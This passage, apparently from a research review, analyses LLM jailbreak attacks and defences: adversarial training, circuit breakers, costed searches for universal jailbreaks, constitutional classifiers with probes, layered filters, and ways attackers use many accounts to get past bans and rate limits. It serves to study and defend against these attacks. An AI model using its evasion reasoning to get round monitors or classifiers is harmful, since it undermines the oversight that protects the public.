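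The theorem also gives little indication of how hard the prompt is to find. Wolf and colleagues construct it by sampling from the bad part, which an outside attacker doesn't have, and the proof doesn't imply that random misspelling will produce it. The proof also doesn't cover a separate filter that blocks the reply. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, give a second proof that jailbreaks are unavoidable, but they assume that safety training leaves harmful replies possible. Their argument wouldn't apply to a method that removed those replies either.

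Another of Wolf and colleagues' results is that each refusal the model writes in a conversation counts as evidence for the good part, so the attacker needs more text to overcome it. PAIR avoids this by sending every prompt without a record of earlier refusals. Wolf and colleagues also found that the estimated $D$ was about five times as large in the safety-trained Llama as in the base model. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger, and leave that question open.

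### Training on attacks

The most direct response is adversarial training: generate attacks that work on the current model, train it to refuse them and repeat. If $\ell$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ responds, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{a \in A} \ell(\theta, a(x))\right],$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks the developer can search. The inner step finds the worst attack on each request $x$, and the outer step trains against it. The weakness lies in $A$, because a real attacker can use methods outside it.

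Claude v1.3 seems to illustrate this. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. The model also refused a harmless request in the same format. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of their other attacks worked.

Qi and colleagues tried to fix shallow refusals by training Llama 2 7B on replies that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. They used only 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary ones to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

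| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42% | 3% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57% | 5% |
| GCG, on AdvBench requests | 66% | 19% |
| Varied sampling settings | 55% | 11% |

The last row is the most relevant to repeated attempts, since it shows that sampling finds fewer harmful replies when refusals are deeper. The training reduced the model's general helpfulness only slightly, with its win rate in a comparison falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But GCG still worked on about a fifth of the requests, even though it targeted only the opening of the reply. An attack designed for the new training might do better.

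More recent methods extend the same idea. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did, and that the models better resisted attacks that supply the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues insert harmful passages at random points in a refusal, pick the one most likely to derail the model, and train the model to recover from it. This helped against their own insertion attack, but was only competitive with other methods on several common jailbreaks.

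Gains against one attack may not carry over to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. After ten queries per request, the success rate of PAIR, a black-box attack, fell from 98% to 75% with the extra training, but the rate for a set of fixed templates fell only from 86% to 83%. The rate for GCG, a gradient-based attack, rose from 36% to 67%, so the extra training apparently made that attack easier.

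Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, asked whether defences fail only because harm is hard to define. They gave models a rule with no grey areas, never to write the word "purple", and existing defences based on training or input processing still failed to enforce it. So a perfect definition of harm would not be enough. Ehghaghi and colleagues also cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and reported success rates above 90%, although the original tests of those defences had found almost no failures.

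### Interrupting harmful output

Circuit breakers are meant to work without developers having to anticipate each attack. During training, the developer shows the model harmful replies and changes its weights so that its internal activity moves away from the pattern that would normally produce them, while its activity on harmless text stays the same. If this works, how a request is disguised matters less, because the model stops writing coherently once it starts to produce something harmful. This can happen at any point in the reply, so the method also addresses shallow refusal.

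Circuit breakers helped against Best-of-N, but only partly. They only roughly halved its success rate on a small Llama model. Cygnet resisted more strongly, but lost most of that resistance once Hughes and colleagues rewrote its general instructions. A circuit breaker still learns from examples of harmful replies, so it can miss unfamiliar ones, and if it acts late, it may let useful information through first. These results are from 2024, and a provider could have improved the method considerably since then.

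### Reasoning about the rules first

A developer can also train a model to assess a request against a safety policy before answering. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and then a decision that controls the rest of the reply. Safety training usually affects mainly the opening words of a reply, but with this method its effect was spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision.

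This approach is appealing if mismatched generalisation is the problem. A model that can read a coded request could decode it first and then judge what it means, using its full abilities for safety. Wei and colleagues argued that defences would need to match the model's skills in this way.

But the assessment is itself generated text, so an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get a wrong assessment, as happened with SAGE. Dutt and colleagues also describe attacks that influence the reasoning, leading a model to justify a harmful answer to itself step by step.

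Reasoning ability alone has not stopped these attacks. Best-of-N worked on OpenAI's o1, and both models that Li and colleagues taught a code through examples could reason. Longer reasoning could give a model more chances to recognize a disguised request, or give an attacker more text to steer. None of these experiments varied only the length of the reasoning, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

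### Are newer models better trained or better guarded?

Tests by Deniz and colleagues showed that the best recent models resist attacks far better than those of 2024, so developers might have largely closed these openings. That would be consistent with the explanations above, which imply that some chance of failure will remain under current methods, but not that it must be large enough for an attacker to use.

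Training probably explains some of the good results. Qwen3.5 9B, which people can run without any outside filter, got almost full marks in the same tests. However, those tests relied mostly on fixed prompts, which are the easiest attacks to train against.

For closed models, it is much harder to measure how much training contributes, because an outside tester sees only the combined result of the model and its filters. The empty replies in Franco's study may have come from the model's own training or from a separate filter, which might then account for most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against TAP. Excluding those replies can also bias the comparison, since a good filter blocks the attempts most likely to succeed and leaves an unrepresentative sample.

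Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights but not all their safeguards. Running the same attacks on both products would show how much Fable's extra safeguards add to what the model learned in training, which would partly separate the effects of training from those of safeguards.

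## What does it cost to break a current model?

An expert with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist attack. Cryptographers similarly rate a cipher by its work factor, the amount of computing needed to break it. A cipher with a high enough work factor is secure in practice, even though trying every key would eventually reveal the right one. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that language models should be judged by the same standard. A developer may not need to make harmful help impossible to get, as long as getting it costs the attacker more than it is worth to them.

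An attack success rate doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first query, while another complies only on the tenth. With a limit of ten queries, the success rate is 100% for both, although the second took ten times as many queries. Counting queries helps, but some attacks require far more computation per query than others. Before each query, GCG tests more than 100 candidate suffixes on the model, whereas a template attack only pastes the request into fixed text.

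### Counting the computing

Ehghaghi and colleagues put different attacks on a common scale by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model with $P$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes about

$$C \approx 2PL$$

operations. The cost of an attack is the sum of this over every model involved, including the target, the judge and any attacker model. They measured how much computing each attack had used per request, on average, by the time it had succeeded on half of the 200 HarmBench requests. Each attack had at most ten queries per request.

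The table gives the results in trillions of operations, or TFLOPs. A dash means that the attack never reached 50%.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example replies | – | – | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
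| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG used about ten times as much compute as PAIR and 17 times as much as the templates. Its success rate after ten queries was also lower, at 73%, compared with 97% for PAIR and 94% for the templates.

GCG took 20 times as much computing on the largest Qwen model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from running a bigger model, since the largest has about 15 times as many parameters and each run of it takes about 15 times as much computing. The increase is therefore weak support for the claim by Ehghaghi and colleagues that size protects against this kind of attack. The larger model was still somewhat more resistant, as GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%.

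Including the judge also inflates the compute estimates. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens to assess each reply, while the target writes only a few hundred. By the formula, checking the replies accounts for most of the compute in a template attack, and an attacker could avoid this by reading them personally.

Tulu 3 became less resistant in the later stages of its training, and the compute needed to break it fell too. The template attack took 52 TFLOPs after the model had trained on example replies, but half as much on the final version.

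Extra safety training raised the computing needed to break Qwen3-4B from 31 to 45 TFLOPs with PAIR and from 21 to 25 with the templates. The protection was very uneven. Reaching 50% success with templates took about five times as much computing for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the training data covered some kinds of harm much better than others.

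None of these models has a work factor that would deter anyone. Running GCG on all 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics chip, or a few minutes per request at most, and the other attacks took less than 20 seconds per request. These are small open models that an attacker can run at home. Someone attacking a closed model pays the provider for each query, so for the leading models it makes more sense to measure the cost in money.

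### A price for four leading models

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published such prices in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks in the main models of four companies. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

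They started from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request. The others add supporting context, change the form of the text or follow up on the model's first reply. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500 that seemed likely to work. All of the attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to the model's replies.

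Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. A reply counted as a success only if three automated checks agreed that it complied, addressed the request, and contained enough of the specific harmful content the researchers had listed in advance.

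| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of each, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |

The two older models they tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none.

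About 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. Someone with the expert's knowledge would therefore usually succeed on the first try. The expert mostly knew which techniques to use, relying on a few effective ones and leaving out others that did nothing or made the attack worse. The expert's attacks also did best in the same domains as the random ones, which suggests that the expert's attacks exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

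Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. The full results don't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain. The older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology when the expert chose the attacks. Grok 4.5 had none, but it had a similar number or more in each of the other four domains. Its developer seems to have fixed the weakness in biology and left the other domains much as they were.

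The automated checks may explain part of the biology result. When people reviewed 600 replies, they found that the checks had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and usually fall short of the 75% threshold. Filters probably explain more. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's interface blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model could answer, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Neither blocked any of the cyber requests.

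The checks rarely made the opposite mistake, wrongly flagging only 2% of the replies that were not jailbreaks. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the zeros, because the reviewers also read 100 randomly chosen replies each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful jailbreaks.

### Where the dollar figures come from

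FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on random attacks against Grok 4.5 and found 63 jailbreaks, an average of $58 each. A real attacker might need only one jailbreak. The average also counts 63 variations on one idea the same as 63 separate discoveries, so a model with a single weakness looks as exposed as a model with many.

Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The expected cost is roughly

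$$\text{cost} \approx c \times m \times \frac{1}{u} \times r,$$

where $c$ is the price of a query, $m$ is the average number of queries spent on each attack, $u$ is the share of attacks that are universal, and $r$ is a correction for near-duplicates. The attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Each survivor then gets a test on 103 requests, which is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably.

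Excluding biology, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 per domain on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the first eight-request test, the search would cost roughly five to eleven times as much, because the attacker would waste far more queries on attacks that don't work.

The two methods rank the models in the same order but the domains differently. By the simple average, cyber was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok, at $24. In the attacker model, it was the most expensive of the four domains with a known jailbreak, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were close variants of each other. The figures are good enough to show that Grok costs hundreds of dollars or less to break, but not to compare one domain with another.

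### What a search that finds nothing can show

The bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol uses the same reasoning as the limit on a single request after repeated failures. If a share $u$ of all random attacks are universal, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is $(1-u)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$u \approx \frac{3}{1000}.$$

So the true share of attacks that produce a universal jailbreak is probably below about 0.3%, or one in 330. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of tries. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need about 330 attacks on average to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI priced a search of that length at $14,200.

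That is a limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of attacks are universal jailbreaks, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 attacks.

The bound also depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. It is the same $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. If one attack in 400 worked on one model and one in a million on another, 1,000 tries could find nothing on either, and both would get the same bound. Running 10,000 attacks without a success would raise the bound tenfold, even with the same safeguards.

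The $14,200 bound is probably too high for an attacker who screens attacks by dropping those that fail after eight requests. FAR.AI gives the same bound for this attacker as for one who tests every attack on all 103 requests. But on a model where nearly everything fails, screening should cut the cost of each failed attack to about a thirteenth. The bound would then be closer to $1,000, which is still five to ten times what the same attacker would pay to break Grok. FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" therefore looks less certain than the ranking of the models.

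Other evidence suggests that the zeros reflect strong safeguards and not just a short search. The same 1,000 random attacks yielded dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok, and the expert's 500 attacks also yielded none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also ran the first stage on these two models at medium reasoning, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak than high reasoning does. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. That is about 80 years on a single chip, so it would be surprising if 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques had turned up something OpenAI missed.

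### What the price leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, such as revising a prompt after each refusal, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They note that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. The results are therefore least informative about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since a serious attacker whose fixed prompts failed would try another method.

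The price covers only the fees for using the model. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, collection of techniques and automated checks, which took skilled people time to build. Timm and colleagues say that, for anyone without these tools, the figures show which models are harder to break but not what breaking them would cost.

The price also doesn't include the risk of getting caught. Trying 330 attacks on eight requests each means sending more than 2,600 prompts that ask for help with weapons or hacking, any of which could get the account suspended.

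This price overstates what some attackers would need to spend, though, because a person with only one question doesn't need a universal jailbreak. An attack that works on 30% of requests would fail FAR.AI's test but still be useful to someone willing to try a few similar attacks.

Some requests didn't need a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each request to each model ten times without one. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. All four models withheld harmful help on the other 180 requests, which stated the harmful purpose more openly.

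A model can also withstand every attack in FAR.AI's collection and do much worse against a different set of attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training methods, so these rates may describe the models without their usual filters. If so, the filters probably accounted for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to FAR.AI's attacks.

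### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, which captures some of the labour that FAR.AI's price leaves out. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 explains the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described. In the ten-minute test, the expert found a publicly known weakness and applied it. In the seven-hour test, on a model released six months later, the expert had to invent a new attack. Both attacks got answers to requests about biological misuse, and they worked about equally well once found.

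This is a 40-fold increase, but it compares only two systems in one of the most heavily defended domains. In an example from Davies, breaking the safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Like Deniz and colleagues, the institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much the developer works on defences, not on the model's general ability. A more capable model can even be easier to break if it can process a language or code that its filter cannot.

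According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers took six hours in spring 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had given them, including tasks with many steps. A couple of months later, FAR.AI tried its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after the institute's test and may have fixed the vulnerability by then, although the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Still, the six-hour result shows that a model can have a universal jailbreak that a skilled person finds within a day, and FAR.AI's static attacks might well have missed it.

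More recent models seem to take longer to break. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI also tests every leading open-weight release, but has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Gleave's estimate of weeks is informal and doesn't come from a timed test, so it is hard to compare with the institute's numbers. If it is roughly right, breaking the best-defended models now costs far more in skilled labour than in usage fees.

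The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than the seven hours of expert time to develop a similar attack. But once somebody shares a working prompt, breaking the model takes everyone much less effort until the developer blocks that prompt.

### One prompt on 23 models

In September 2025, an independent researcher built a reusable jailbreak prompt in two or three hours, using techniques that had been public for years. The researcher then spent about three days testing it and confirmed that it worked without changes on three of the four leading models of the time. The researcher later tried the prompt, which remains unpublished, on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

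On the nine most vulnerable models, between 84% and 100% of the requests drew replies with the highest possible score for harmful detail. These models included Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and all the DeepSeek models in the test, which are open-weight models with no outside filter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, also failed completely. Three newer Claude models never gave a top-scoring reply, and neither did Meta's newer closed model, Muse Spark 1.1. With reasoning switched on, Muse Spark's interface blocked every request.

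Letting a model reason before it answered usually made it harder to jailbreak. The attack success rate on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 99% to 24%, and on its successor K3 from 20% to zero. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 92% to 99%. The researcher read the available reasoning, and it suggests that the older Gemini models used the extra reasoning to add harmful detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted better with reasoning than without, but still answered 19 of the 29 cyber requests.

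Grok 4.5 resisted this prompt almost entirely, giving only one partly complete harmful reply. Earlier Grok models were among the easiest to break with it in late 2025, and the researcher had since tried to warn the affected developers, so Grok's developer may have blocked this specific prompt. FAR.AI's random search still found dozens of other prompts that worked on Grok 4.5.

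## Can filters and account monitoring stop someone who keeps trying?

Safety training usually leaves a small chance that a model will give harmful help, so companies that run their own models add classifiers, which are separate models that read the traffic and block what looks dangerous. These companies can also monitor each customer's behavior over time and close accounts. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, sorts the safeguards that developers add at deployment into monitoring and access control.

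### What a separate classifier adds

Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between a chat model's helpfulness and its safety training, for example by telling a persuasive story. A classifier doesn't have this conflict because it only decides whether a text is harmful, although a good disguise can still hide what the text is about. The developer can also retrain a classifier, or make it stricter, without changing the main model.

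An input classifier checks the prompt and can stop an openly harmful request before the model answers, but it has to predict what the model would say. An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway, so it matters much less how the attacker disguised the request, as long as the reply is readable. A third kind, called a probe, uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing each token. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

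### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the best-documented system of this kind, which they built at Anthropic. It starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that says which content to allow and which to block. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. The researchers turn the rules into training data in four steps:

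1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The researchers add ordinary requests collected from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what to leave alone.

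They then train language models on the resulting data to classify inputs and outputs. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new data.

After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Write $t_1, \dots, t_k$ for the tokens so far and $y = 1$ for a harmful reply. The system stops the reply at the first $k$ for which

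$$p(y = 1 \mid t_1, \dots, t_k) > \tau.$$

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless replies, such as help with chemistry homework. The system can't take back words the user has already seen, so a late flag lets some information out. During testing, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made it look as if one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

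### Two tests with human attackers

In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by prototype classifiers. Participants had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none succeeded. Nobody got more than six of the ten answers in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

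The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable, so the team built a version that refused fewer of them and needed less compute. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the new version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the share of real conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

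Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week in February 2025 trying to get a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

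One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a good result for the defence, but it can't be compared with the seven hours that a UK government expert needed for another system. The 3,700 hours are the combined total for 339 people, many of whom must have tried the same things. The conditions also differed from real misuse. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could normally have patched them and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

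### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in judging prompts and replies separately, because some replies look innocent unless one knows what the user asked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. In the paper's tests, this roughly halved the number of serious flaws that attackers found per query, but it cost 50% more to run.

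Checking in two stages reduced the compute needed. A probe scans all traffic and passes the suspicious part, about 5.5%, to a larger exchange classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The probe itself is very simple. If $\psi_t$ is the list of the model's activations at token $t$, the probe computes a weighted sum,

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b,$$

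and smooths it over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set it off. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

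The table compares four versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk flaws found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
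| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest gain is the final system's lower overhead, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% rate from 2025. Compared with the rebuilt version of the old system in the table, refusals fell by about a third.

It is less certain that the final system is also harder to break. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the old system's rate, their 198,000 queries would have found 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So the final system is probably better than the old one, but one flaw is too little data to tell whether it is better than the two versions in between. The comparison is also weaker because the team changed the questions and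 the prize structure along the way.

A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe in 569,000 queries, but experts working outside the programme then found several, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

An attacker who has to distort a conversation to get past a filter may get worse answers from the model. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 an exam of difficult science questions while using two attacks of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers. The model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two scores suggests that a future attack could reduce performance much less.

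### When layers multiply

Sharma and colleagues compare their defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack blocks most straight paths through it if the holes are in different places.

Suppose that two layers each miss 1% of attempts. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}).$$

If two layers of defence each miss 1% of attempts and fail independently, only 0.01% of attempts get past both. But the attempts that get past the first layer are unusual, and whatever makes them unusual may also get them past the second. If the second layer misses half of them, 0.5% of attempts get through. That is 50 times as many as if the layers failed independently, and half as many as with one layer alone.

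The next table shows the chance of at least one success after repeated attempts, assuming that each attempt is a fresh draw.

| Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses | Attempts that pass both | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |

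An attacker who makes 10,000 tries, the number Hughes and colleagues used for text, has a 63% chance of getting past even two fully independent layers. A third independent layer with the same miss rate would reduce that to 1%. But it is hard to make layers independent when developers train them all on similar data.

Layered filters work better when the layers are built differently. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, that test used a fixed set of old jailbreaks, and an attacker who targets the combination itself may find attacks that both layers miss.

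One layer of safeguards can fail without changing how the finished product behaves. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a near miss in October. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of OpenAI's model before its release. With the external classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. Versions with all their safeguards on refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused even without the classifiers. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen every request refused throughout, and would have missed that the classifiers were at first blocking nearly all of them.

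### An automated attack on deployed classifiers

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack, which saw only whether the filter had flagged each attempt, found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210 and 800,000 queries. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

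The low price is misleading on its own. The institute's researchers spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with their help. They withheld the code and some details. They ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they say repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned.

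The result is a problem for any defence that judges each message separately, because the attack learned enough from several hundred thousand answers, even though each was only "blocked" or "not blocked". Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers would be enough by themselves and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

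### The trail that a search leaves

An attack that takes 660,000 queries is very easy to notice if the provider monitors each account. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter wrongly flags one harmless message in 2,000, and that the provider suspends any account with five flags in a month. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless messages a month has about a one in 6,000 chance of suspension, provided the false flags fall at random. If the filter flags half of an attacker's attempts, the attacker reaches five flags after about ten attempts. The suspension rule therefore cuts the number of queries an attacker can make from one account from hundreds of thousands to about ten, even though the filter is no more accurate.

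With 100 million honest customers like the one above, the rule would wrongly suspend about 17,000 a month. Some customers would also get more false flags than others. A toxicologist, for example, might get five in a morning. A provider therefore needs a way to review cases before or after it acts. OpenAI describes human review of possible violations and lets users appeal bans. SC Media reported that OpenAI also considers how severe the behaviour is and whether the user has repeated it, and that it has milder options, such as sending a suspicious prompt to a less capable model.

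Monitoring works best against attacks that need a very large number of tries. PAIR's successes in 2023 often took only a few dozen queries, few enough for an attacker to hide by spreading them across a handful of accounts. A finished jailbreak is even harder to notice because the filter doesn't flag it. Someone who copies a working prompt from a friend makes almost no failed attempts, so the provider has to catch the person who searched for the prompt or find the misuse by reviewing conversations later.

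### Bans, limits and attackers with many accounts

The obvious way around a ban is to open another account. If an attacker has $A$ accounts, the provider allows $k$ flags on each, and the filter flags a share $f$ of attempts, the total number of attempts is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{Ak}{f}.$$

If each account is allowed five flags and half of the attempts are flagged, 660,000 queries would take 66,000 accounts. Even at a dollar each, those accounts would cost $66,000, or 200 times what UK AISI spent on queries to Anthropic's system. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard accounts are to get. Requiring a verified phone number, a payment card or an identity document raises the price of an account, although stolen accounts and identities lower it again. These checks also deter honest people who would rather stay anonymous.

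The formula assumes that the provider treats each account separately. If the provider can tell that 500 accounts belong to one person, it can close them together. OpenAI aims to ban a user's other accounts and detect new ones, and its *Usage policies* (2026) warn customers that they may lose access if they get around its safeguards. The messages could also help to link accounts. Best-of-N, for example, sends thousands of misspelled copies of one request, and correcting the spelling would make most of the similarity visible. An attacker can make the accounts look less alike, but that takes more skill and makes the attack less simple.

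Rate limits slow a search down even if nobody recognises it as an attack. OpenAI was already using them in the days of GPT-3, along with quotas on the amount of text. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost two years to send 660,000 queries. But 100 accounts could finish in a week. Strict limits also hinder businesses that send large volumes of ordinary traffic.

Patching shortens the time a jailbreak keeps working. A developer can add examples of a new jailbreak to the training data for its classifiers, or add another classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 in June 2026. If the attacker's search is slow, the filter may change before it finishes, wasting some of the earlier work. But the developer has to learn of the jailbreak first, and blocking one prompt doesn't stop someone who can find the next one automatically. None of these measures applies to an open-weight model running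 on the attacker's own computer.

### How OpenAI says it combines them

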